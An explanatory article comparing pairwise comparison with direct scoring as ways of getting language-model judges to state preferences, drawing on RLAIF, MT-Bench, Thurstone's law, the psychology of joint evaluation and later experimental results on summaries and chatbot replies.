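# Pairwise comparison and direct scoring as ways of eliciting preference judgments from language models

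## What are the two ways of asking a model which text is better?

Pairwise comparison and direct scoring are two ways to have a large language model evaluate writing. In pairwise comparison, the model reads two texts in one prompt and picks the better one. In direct scoring, it reads a single text and gives it a number, and whoever runs the evaluation compares the numbers for two texts to infer which one the model prefers. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and the texts it evaluates usually come from other language models.

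Developers use a judge's preferences to evaluate chatbots and to train them. To find out whether a new chatbot is better than the last, they need verdicts on open-ended answers, which have no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, built two benchmarks of such answers and turned to judges because human votes were slow and costly to collect. For training, developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of texts, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to write texts that the reward model rates highly. A judge can make the choices instead of people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labelling one pair of summaries cost about $0.06 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and $0.67 with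 hired annotators, at the prices of the time. *SUMFORU* (2025), a system for summarising product reviews, turns a judge's pairwise comparisons of candidate summaries into rewards for training.

### One forum post, two prompts

Lee and colleagues used a post from the discussion site Reddit, whose writer had adopted two kittens that caught a parasite in the adoption agency's foster home. The writer asks whether the agency must refund the fee or help pay for treatment. Summary 1 includes the agency's disclaimer of liability for vet bills, the diagnosis of Giardia two days later, and the writer's question about how to get the fee back. Summary 2 is much shorter and mentions only that the kittens have a parasite and that the writer would like to know about reimbursement.

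Lee and colleagues used both formats on Reddit summaries, comparison to label training pairs and scoring to supply rewards directly. Applied to the kitten post, their simplest prompts come to this:

| | Pairwise comparison | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the prompt | The post, Summary 1 and Summary 2 | The post and one summary |
| Request | Output 1 or 2 for the better summary | Give a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect) |
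| Last words of the prompt | Preferred Summary= | SCORE: |
| Answer | 1 | 7 for Summary 1; in a separate call, 5 for Summary 2 |
| Preference | Summary 1 | Summary 1, because 7 is more than 5 |

The two scores are invented for illustration, but the choice of Summary 1 matches the most likely rationale from Google's PaLM 2, the judge in these experiments. When Lee and colleagues instead sampled a rationale with some randomness, it favored Summary 2 and listed the mention of Giardia as a strength, though only Summary 1 mentions Giardia. A judge that scores one summary at a time cannot make that particular mistake, because its prompt doesn't include the other summary.

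Zheng and colleagues wrote two prompts for judging chatbot replies, and many later evaluations use similar ones. Both prompts list qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ask for a short explanation before the verdict. The comparison prompt asks for a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tells the judge not to favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. The scoring prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10 and includes none of these warnings, although the one about length would also apply to a single answer. An experiment comparing the two prompts therefore tests some differences in wording as well as the difference in format.

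*Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "direct prompting" for a plain request to choose between two texts, with no list of aspects to consider and no instruction to think step by step. The judge still has to explain its preference before naming A or B. Direct prompting is thus a form of pairwise comparison, not direct scoring. Yan and colleagues tested several ways of asking for a choice but did not test scores for single texts, so when a more elaborate prompt beats direct prompting in their results, that isn't evidence that choosing beats scoring.

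### From the answer to a preference

The simplest way to learn what the judge prefers is to read the verdict it wrote. But a bare "A" hides how close the decision was. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, describe two ways to recover this. Someone who can see only the model's text can put the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count: if seven answers out of ten name A, the estimated probability that A is better is 0.7. Where the model's own probabilities are available, one call is enough. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one can stop it at the point where the answer is due and look up the two labels:

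p(A better) = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

The division discards the probability the model gave to other continuations. If "A" has probability 0.54, "B" has 0.36 and all other continuations have a total of 0.10, then p(A better) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6.

Lee and colleagues extracted preferences in this way, using "1" and "2" as the labels. They trained their reward model on the fractions because a value such as 0.6 carries more information than an all-or-nothing label. When they wanted the judge to reason first, they had it write a rationale, added the rationale to the prompt, and then read the probabilities. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to offset position bias, the tendency to choose a text because of its position in the prompt.

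How a judge's answer is extracted can change the answer. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) kept the prompt and the random settings fixed and varied only the output format, from a small structured record to a bare token. The judge gave the same answer in both formats on 47.2% of 500 items. The answers were on a five-point scale, so even a small shift counted as disagreement, but the changes were not just noise, since 146 items moved from A to B and only 3 moved from B to A. Jha traced the effect to the extra tokens that surround the answer in the structured record. Papers seldom give details of how they extracted answers, which makes their agreement figures hard to interpret.

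With direct scoring, the text with the higher score is preferred, but equal scores show no preference. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. On a nine-point scale, whole-number scores from GPT-4o tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard set of text pairs with known preferences, and scores from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35%. Averaging the possible scores, each weighted by its probability, gives finer numbers. Wang and colleagues also tried a hybrid format, in which the judge sees both texts in one prompt but gives each a score.

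Ties account for most of the disagreement between the formats in at least one case. When Zheng and colleagues put the first-turn answers of their benchmark to GPT-4 in both formats, the choices and the scores matched on 70% of pairs. Where both formats produced a winner, they matched on 97%. (A choice that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie.)

### The summaries and replies that serve as tests

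Testing a judge's preferences requires texts that people have already evaluated. For summaries, the standard source is TL;DR. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected Reddit posts, generated competing summaries, and paid people to choose between them. The public release contains 64,832 comparisons. SummEval is a smaller dataset of 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each. Instead of choosing between summaries, people rated each one for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

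Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and MT-Bench both record human preferences between chatbot replies. For the helpfulness dialogues, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with any text-based task. At each turn, they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, with little guidance about what those words meant. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in fields from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

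Human judgments come in the same two formats as the judge's, and the format affects how one measures success. People chose between texts in TL;DR, the helpfulness dialogues and MT-Bench, and they rated texts individually in SummEval.

### Agreement and rank correlation

When people have chosen between the same texts, the natural measure of a judge is agreement, the share of pairs on which it prefers the text that people preferred. Lee and colleagues call this "AI labeler alignment", and Yan and colleagues call it accuracy. Suppose people rank four summaries, from best to worst, as W, X, Y, Z, and the judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z. The judge and the people differ on one of the six pairs, X and Y, so agreement is five out of six, or 83%.

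Random guessing between two texts would match people's preferences 50% of the time, so 60% agreement is much closer to guessing than to perfection. If "tie" is allowed as a third answer, random guessing succeeds only a third of the time, and the same judge can have very different agreement rates depending on whether ties are included. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% without them.

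Where people gave ratings, researchers more often use the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated ones. With n items and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. In the example W and Z keep their ranks and X and Y each move by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Liusie and colleagues multiply the figure by 100, so that the same result would appear in their tables as 80. Chance level for this measure is 0, and a correlation of 50 on that scale is far better than an agreement of 50%.

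Direct scores can be sorted into a ranking, but pairwise choices have to be combined first. Liusie and colleagues rank the texts by the share of comparisons each one wins. Comparing every pair of N texts in both orders takes N(N − 1) prompts, so the 16 summaries of a SummEval passage require 240 prompts, compared with 16 for direct scoring.

### How far people agree with one another

No judge can match human choices perfectly when people disagree with each other. In the training data for TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other on 73% of a subset of comparisons, give or take 4 points. Their agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and rose to about 95% when they discussed them. Judging helpfulness appears to be no easier. Bai and colleagues report only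 about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, while *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on an earlier OpenAI assistant, reports 72.6% agreement among labelers who had passed a screening test.

On TL;DR, the best possible judge would agree with a single labeler somewhat more than 72% of the time, the rate at which labelers agree with each other. Suppose that a fraction q of labelers would prefer summary A. Two labelers picked at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The best possible judge always sides with the majority, so it agrees with a random labeler with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If all pairs were equally contested, 72% agreement between labelers would imply a split of about 83 to 17 on each, and the best judge would reach 83%. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly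 divided on the rest, the best judge would reach exactly 72%. The actual maximum is between these two figures.

A judge may agree with people more often than people agree with each other without being the better evaluator. A well-known result from Zheng and colleagues should be read with this in mind. On the first turn of MT-Bench, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in software engineering, using human ratings of code summaries, code readability and the notes that programmers attach to their changes. Earlier studies had compared the judge with the median of several raters, which smooths out individual quirks, but had compared the raters with one another. The 2026 paper made the comparison fairer by comparing each rater with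 the median of the others. The best judge from each of the three original studies then scored below people overall.

Agreement rates also depend on which pairs are selected. Lee and colleagues considered 78% agreement on TL;DR good because human agreement was 73–77%, but they had kept only pairs on which the human labeler was highly confident, which are presumably easier. Wang and colleagues used only the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench pairs on which the human votes were unanimous, so their MT-Bench percentages cannot be compared with those of Zheng and colleagues.

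Some of the human disagreement comes from what the question asks and could be reduced. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when asked for one overall preference and on 69% when asked about helpfulness alone. Ties also cause disagreement. Annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one saw a tie and the other a winner.

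A judge's measured agreement with people depends partly on who the people are. Jha analysed the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had labelled each pair of replies. The two experts gave different labels half the time. Even when both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of pairs. Three judges that Jha tested all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A gap of that size between two judges tested on different datasets may therefore be due only to who did the labelling.

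## Why might choosing be easier than scoring?

A judge that scores a summary out of 10 has to decide how good it is and which number represents that quality. It can choose between two summaries without assigning numbers. The best-known argument for comparison is that assigning numbers adds error, because scoring, unlike choosing, requires a stable scale. This argument assumes that the judge's scale shifts between one scoring and the next. If the judge is harsh and takes a point off every text, the difference between two scores stays the same.

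Another argument is that a second text supplies a reference point. If a summary mentions four facts from a post, a judge may be unable to tell whether four is a lot until it sees a rival summary with seven. The reference point helps only if the judge lacks a standard of its own. Comparison also makes small differences easier to detect. Two summaries that differ only in one date might both get an 8 when read separately, but the discrepancy is easy to spot when they share a prompt. This argument assumes that the differences comparison reveals are the ones that matter.

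### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone put comparison into mathematical form almost a century ago. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people who compare the same two handwriting samples several times do not always reach the same verdict. He concluded that a sample makes a slightly different impression on each occasion. He defined his scale so that the impressions of one sample form a normal distribution, or bell curve, around a typical value, and assumed that people pick whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The law is

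S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their impressions, and r is the correlation between the two deviations within a single comparison. The remaining term, x₁₂, converts the share of choices that favour sample 1 into standard deviations: it is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.75 for 77% and 1 for 84%. One can also run the formula in the other direction and predict choices from qualities:

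P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / σ_d)

where σ_d is the square root in the first formula and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, has the same structure but uses a logistic curve, which is easier to compute:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)/σ))

A larger σ makes choices more random. Under this model, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If X beats Y three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and Y beats Z two times out of three (2 to 1), then X should beat Z with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. So a set of choices can produce numerical scores without anyone assigning a number, as long as the choices are not strongly intransitive.

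### When one choice beats two scores

Suppose two summaries have true qualities of 3.6 and 3.9, and a judge scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The difference between the scores is 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The better summary therefore gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.3/0.71), or about 66%. Rounding the scores to whole numbers would also produce ties. If the judge instead compares the summaries directly, and its error in estimating the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, it picks the better one with probability Φ(0.3/0.4), or about 77%.

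The advantage of choosing depends on the assumption that its error is 0.4. Choosing beats scoring only if that error is below about 0.71, so the case for comparison has to rest on measurements.

Thurstone's formula can produce an error of 0.4 with each impression still varying by 0.5, but only if the correlation r between the two errors is 0.68. Thurstone described one source of positive correlation. A reader in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, so the two errors partly cancel. He also described contrast, in which a fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. At r = −0.5 the error grows to 0.87, and the choice is right only 64% of the time, slightly less often than the scores. For complex material such as handwriting and children's drawings, Thurstone thought the contrast effect was slight and that r could safely be set to zero. The error is then 0.71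 again, and comparison has no advantage over scoring.

Comparison could still be more accurate than scoring when r is zero if much of the error in scores comes from assigning the number. Suppose the impression of each item varies by 0.3, and turning it into a number adds an independent error of 0.4. The total error in each score is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, as in the example. A direct choice avoids the second error, leaving only the errors in the two impressions. These combine to √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, and the choice is right 76% of the time.

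Repeated scoring can have the same effect. Averaging three independent scores for each summary reduces the error in the difference from 0.71 to 0.41 and brings accuracy to 77%, but it requires six scorings instead of one comparison.

### People who compared and people who rated

A general objection to the idea that choosing is easier is that scores seem to contain at least as much information as a choice, since anyone can turn two scores into a choice but nobody can recover the scores from it. The data processing inequality in information theory formalizes this point by stating that no manipulation of data can add information to it. The objection would hold if people compared two things by silently scoring each and picking the higher score.

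Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger value. They converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

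| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between American cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
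| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, which would be surprising if people were scoring in their heads first. Differences in harshness between people cannot explain the accuracy gap, because the conversion compared each person's scores only with that person's other scores. The gap is widest for distances, where many people could say which of two journeys is longer but have little feel for the mileage. It is narrowest for taglines, the task most like judging a summary. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "error" in those tasks means disagreement among participants, and a bias that everyone shared would lower it.

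The two formats may differ more on subjective questions than the tagline figures suggest. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six such experiments and found the strongest statistical evidence of a difference between direct choices and converted ratings in the more subjective ones, which covered photo ages, search results and taglines. But the strength of this evidence also depends on the number of responses, which ranged from 388 to 1,000 per experiment. A difference between formats also doesn't show which one is closer to the truth.

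A single choice still conveys less information than a score, because it has only two possible values. To test whether greater accuracy made up for this, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people from each group and estimated the true values, using the raw numbers from one group and applying Thurstone's model to the choices of the other. For city distances, using choices roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, the error was slightly lower with numbers (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between draws. Choices gave a more accurate ordering of the items in all three tasks tested.

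Collecting more judgments does not change which format is better, since the error of both shrinks at the same rate. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the better format depends only on how noisy each one is and how widely the items differ in quality. The spread in quality matters because an item that wins every comparison might be slightly or vastly better than the rest, and the choices would be the same. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before picking one.

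### Comparative judgment in exam marking

Examiners have applied the same idea to student essays through comparative judgment. As Leech and Chambers (2022) describe it in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, examiners look at two or more scripts and quickly decide which is better overall, relying on their own sense of good work in the subject. A statistical model then turns the decisions into a score for each script. The method has proved reliable in many settings, but according to *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* (2022), the reason is not entirely clear. Proponents of the method credit the act of comparing, arguing that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones.

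Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, concluded that the number of judgments and the statistics could account for any advantage of comparative judgment, with none due to comparing itself. They took English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England sit at about 16, which examiners had both compared and marked several times. They then checked how well the results of each method predicted the same pupils' achievement on other assessments. Ordinary marks predicted achievement better when several examiners marked each essay, and better still when the researchers applied statistical scaling to the marks. This test is more relevant to summaries than guessing distances is, because it involves long texts and an outside measure of success.

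Some examiners who are asked to compare scripts may instead score each one and choose the higher score. The *Editorial* (2022) of *Research Matters*, a Cambridge journal on assessment, cites observations of examiners who had been told not to mark scripts in the traditional way but found that they could not compare them without doing so. The objection from information theory applies in full to these examiners, because their choices are converted scores.

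### When a second option changes what counts

Besides affecting the amount of error, a second item can change how much weight people give to each quality. Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people see the options together and separate evaluation when they see only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more, though the evidence for this second difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1).

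Hsee's explanation is that anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary. A quality that is hard to judge on its own has little influence when people evaluate options separately, and more when they can compare them.

A further experiment made the effect disappear. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

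| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both players | $228 | $204 |
| Saw one player | $212 | $256 |
| Saw both, and knew the usual range of distortion | $222 | $186 |
| Saw one, and knew the usual range of distortion | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew that most players had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%, those who saw a single player had the same preference as those who saw both. In another study from the same review, 294 students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar test. With no information about the test, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3. A description of the scale can therefore supply a reference point, as a second option can. The reference-point argument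 favours comparison over scoring with a bare scale, but it is much weaker when the scoring prompt describes poor and excellent texts.

The shift in weights helps when the hard-to-judge quality is important. Hsee (1998) found that when each person saw only one set of dishes, people valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so valuing it less makes little sense, and the order reversed when people saw the two sets together.

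But the quality that gains weight need not be important. In a study of a dispute between neighbours, which Hsee and colleagues also review, 75% of participants who saw two settlements together preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When participants rated the settlements one at a time, 71% found the equal split more acceptable. Seeing both options drew attention to the extra $100 and away from fairness, and it is hard to call either preference a mistake. Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that such experiments do not show whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

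Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is usually better, except that it can make people too sensitive to a difference they would never notice if they saw only one option. Someone buying a piano, for example, compares many models in the shop and then lives with one. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that side-by-side evaluation leads people to mispredict how they will feel about such choices. FORRT's entry on the paper, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, with mixed results. In the part that succeeded, people who saw several outcomes together overestimated how much happier an author would be after selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80.

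Judging summaries can raise a problem similar to the piano buyer's, because most readers see only one summary. A judge that compares two may reward a difference that such a reader would not notice. Agreement figures might not reveal this, because the labelers behind TL;DR also saw summaries in pairs and may have given extra weight to the same differences.

### From people to language models

Liusie and colleagues started from the premise that people often find choosing easier than scoring, and asked whether language models do too. On SummEval, the rankings small open models gave to summaries matched human rankings much more closely when the models compared summaries than when they scored them. This is good evidence that the advantage carries over to those models, but weaker evidence for any one explanation, because a shifting scale, a missing reference point and an overlooked detail would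 all produce the same result.

Some explanations of why people find choosing easier fit language models poorly. A model has no moods that change between essays. Given the same prompt and no randomness in its output, it should score a text the same way each time, so its errors are mostly persistent misjudgments of particular texts. Averaging repeated scores from one model may therefore help less than averaging the marks of several examiners. The reference-point argument, however, might apply more strongly to models than to people. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who evaluates options one after another can remember the earlier ones. An examiner marking the fiftieth essay can compare it with the previous 49, while a model that scores each text in a separate call sees none of the others.

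Comparison can also introduce position bias, which Thurstone's formula leaves out and which Liusie and colleagues found to be strong in many of their models. Suppose the judge in the earlier example adds 0.3 points to whichever summary comes first. It then picks the better summary 93% of the time when that summary comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 72% instead of 77%. If the judge adds 0.5 points, the average falls to 64%, below the 66% from separate scores. Judging each pair in both orders can offset this bias, but it takes twice as many comparisons.

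The harmful side of joint evaluation seems to carry over to language models too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing reply in a pair to add a distractor feature, such as a more confident tone. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the replies and 9% when it scored them. As with the neighbours' settlements, a difference mattered more when both options were seen together. The resemblance is only partial, because a confident tone is easy to notice in a single reply, whereas Hsee's hypothesis concerns qualities that are hard to judge alone.

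## Which format agrees better with people on summaries and helpfulness?

A fair test gives one judge the same texts in both formats and compares its preferences with people's. Liusie and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 on two families of small open models, Google's FlanT5 (220 million to 11 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama2-chat (7 or 13 billion). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Today's leading models are far stronger, so these results are mainly of historical interest, although later papers still cite them as evidence in favor of pairwise comparison.

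### Small models on summaries and dialogue

The scoring prompts asked for a number from 1 to 10 for one quality, such as coherence, and the comparison prompts asked which of two summaries was more coherent. On SummEval, FlanT5-3B matched people's coherence ratings with a rank correlation of 14.5 when it scored summaries and 51.2 when it compared them (100 would be a perfect match). Llama2-chat-13B went from 9.9 to 40.9. Averaged over the four qualities that people rated, the correlations are:

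| Judge | Scoring, plain prompt | Scoring, G-Eval | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 13.4 | 18.3 | 43.9 |
| FlanT5-11B | 5.2 | 26.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 6.8 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 6.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 |

G-Eval is a more careful form of direct scoring that uses a detailed prompt for each quality and produces probability-weighted scores. For Llama2-chat-13B, it closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between plain scoring and comparison, and on coherence it reached 53.2, well above the 40.9 from comparison. It closed the whole gap for the 7B version but only about a sixth of it for FlanT5-3B. Much of the advantage of comparison for the Llama2 models therefore came from the weakness of plain scoring.

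The experiment also gave comparison two advantages unrelated to seeing a second text. Liusie and colleagues sampled each score but read each choice directly from the model's probabilities, so only the scores contained sampling noise. Each summary also received one score for each prompt but took part in 30 comparisons, two against each of the 15 other summaries.

The extra comparisons made little difference. When FlanT5-3B ranked only two summaries at a time, it put them in the same order as people's coherence ratings on 68.0% of pairs, and ranking all 16 together raised this to 70.9%. To set these figures beside the result for scoring, one can convert a rank correlation ρ, on its usual scale from −1 to 1, into a rough agreement rate. If the judge's values and people's ratings both follow a bell curve, then

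agreement ≈ 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.145 corresponds to 55% agreement and a correlation of 0.512 to 67%, close to the rates that Liusie and colleagues measured. Comparison therefore raised FlanT5-3B's agreement with people on coherence by about 12 points, and pooling many comparisons can explain only about 3 of them.

Since people rated SummEval's summaries singly, a judge that compares cannot have done better there merely by copying the human procedure.

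The podcast results show that the advantage of comparison can depend on whether one ranks individual summaries or the systems that wrote them. The dataset has 179 podcasts with 15 summaries each, all graded by people on a four-point scale. When ranking the summaries of a single podcast, Llama2-chat-13B rose from 25.3 with scoring to 45.5 with comparison, and the 7B model from 2.6 to 37.4. But when Liusie and colleagues ranked the systems, the 7B model did about equally well in both formats (88.5 for scoring and 88.2 for comparison), because its large errors on single summaries mostly cancelled out over many podcasts. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, likewise found that a judge's accuracy on single pairs does not always carry over to ranking whole systems. A developer who only wants to know which of several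 chatbots is best on average may therefore gain less from comparison than agreement on single pairs suggests.

For dialogue, Liusie and colleagues used TopicalChat, which has 60 conversations with six possible replies to each. Switching from direct scoring to pairwise comparison raised agreement with people from 24.1 to 41.2 for Llama2-chat-13B and from 25.5 to 45.9 for FlanT5-3B, averaged over coherence, continuity, engagingness and naturalness. These qualities are closer to helpfulness than the qualities of a summary are, though none is quite the same thing.

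On one of their tasks, WebNLG, comparison did worse than scoring for two smaller models but better for the two largest. In WebNLG, systems turn short lists of facts into sentences, and people rate whether the sentences keep the meaning. On this quality, FlanT5-3B reached 38.5 by scoring and 12.8 by comparing, and Llama2-chat-7B fell from 17.0 to −5.3. FlanT5-11B rose from 20.8 to 52.4, and Llama2-chat-13B from 5.6 to 53.5. Liusie and colleagues suggest that smaller models could not understand the lists of facts. That cannot be the whole explanation, since FlanT5-3B must have understood something to score as well as it did. It may have been unable to handle a prompt with two candidate texts.

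### GPT-4 on chatbot replies

The earliest large test on helpful replies gave a much closer result. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge MT-Bench answers in both formats, and did the same for 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. GPT-4's agreement with people was:

| | Comparison, ties included | Scoring, ties included | Comparison, without ties | Scoring, without ties |
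|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | 66% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 66% | 59% | 85% | 84% |
| Chatbot Arena | 64% | 60% | 87% | 85% |

With ties included, a human vote for a tie counts as a match only if GPT-4's result was also a tie. GPT-4's ties include cases where its choice changed with the order of the answers. The figures without ties leave out every vote on which the person or GPT-4 had no preference.

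The two 85% figures for the first turn cover different votes, 859 for comparison and 739 for scoring. Scoring ended in a tie more often, probably on the closer pairs, which would make the remaining ones easier. The share of all votes in which GPT-4 named the same winner as the person avoids this problem. It is 0.85 × 859 / 1,343, or 54%, for comparison and 0.85 × 739 / 1,280, or 49%, for scoring. The two formats were equally likely to be right when they named a winner, and they matched people's ties about equally often, so nearly all of comparison's six-point advantage came from naming a winner more often.

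Whether this advantage matters depends on the use. A tie doesn't help a developer choose between two replies, but a developer comparing chatbots over 80 questions can tolerate many ties. Zheng and colleagues themselves later used scoring to evaluate several versions of a chatbot, because it needs far fewer prompts.

The result may also be close because some pairs had an obvious winner, which left little room for one format to beat the other. The six models in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chatbot. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when their win rates were far apart.

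### The same rules in both prompts

A newer experiment covers both instruction following and summaries, with more closely matched prompts. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, mainly studied whether a reference answer helps a judge, but they also report results without one. They used 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

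Their five datasets all record human preferences between two texts. LLMBar-Natural has 100 pairs of replies in which one follows the instruction better. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which the worse reply has some superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone. The MT-Bench set has 200 pairs with expert labels and no ties. InstruSum has 411 pairs of summaries written to an instruction about length, style or focus, and Shi and colleagues kept only pairs on which all annotators agreed. HREF has 355 pairs from tasks such as answering questions and rewriting text. Agreement with people was:

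| Dataset | 11 open models, comparing | 11 open models, scoring | GPT-4o, comparing | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.1% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 90.5% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 61.7% | 65.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| MT-Bench | 74.6% | 68.4% | 79.8% | 74.5% |
| InstruSum | 70.2% | 60.8% | 81.8% | 71.5% |
| HREF | 72.0% | 67.2% | 90.7% | 79.9% |
| Average | 72.3% | 67.8% | 86.9% | 80.0% |

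Shi and colleagues adapted the scoring prompt from the comparison prompt, so the two are closely matched. Both tell the judge to consider first how precisely a text carries out the instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and detail. Both also warn against texts that contain more or less than the instruction asks for, and tell the judge not to give an explanation. The comparison prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the texts and does not allow ties.

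The scoring scale is the weakest part of this test of the two formats. It runs only from 1 to 5, so ties were probably common, and the stated rule, that the text with the higher score wins, doesn't cover them. If ties counted as errors, the agreement figures for direct scoring are lower than they would be with half credit for ties. Pairwise comparison produced no ties because its prompt always forced a choice.

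The columns for the OpenAI models also do not match exactly, because the comparison figures are for GPT-4o alone and the scoring figures are an average of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This difference is unlikely to account for the whole 6.9-point gap. For the formats to be level, GPT-4o would have to reach 86.9% by scoring, and GPT-4.1 would have to reach only 73.1%, since their average is 80.0%. Shi and colleagues also report comparison results for both models on LLMBar-Adversarial, using another prompt, and there the two models' agreement with people differs by only 0.1 points.

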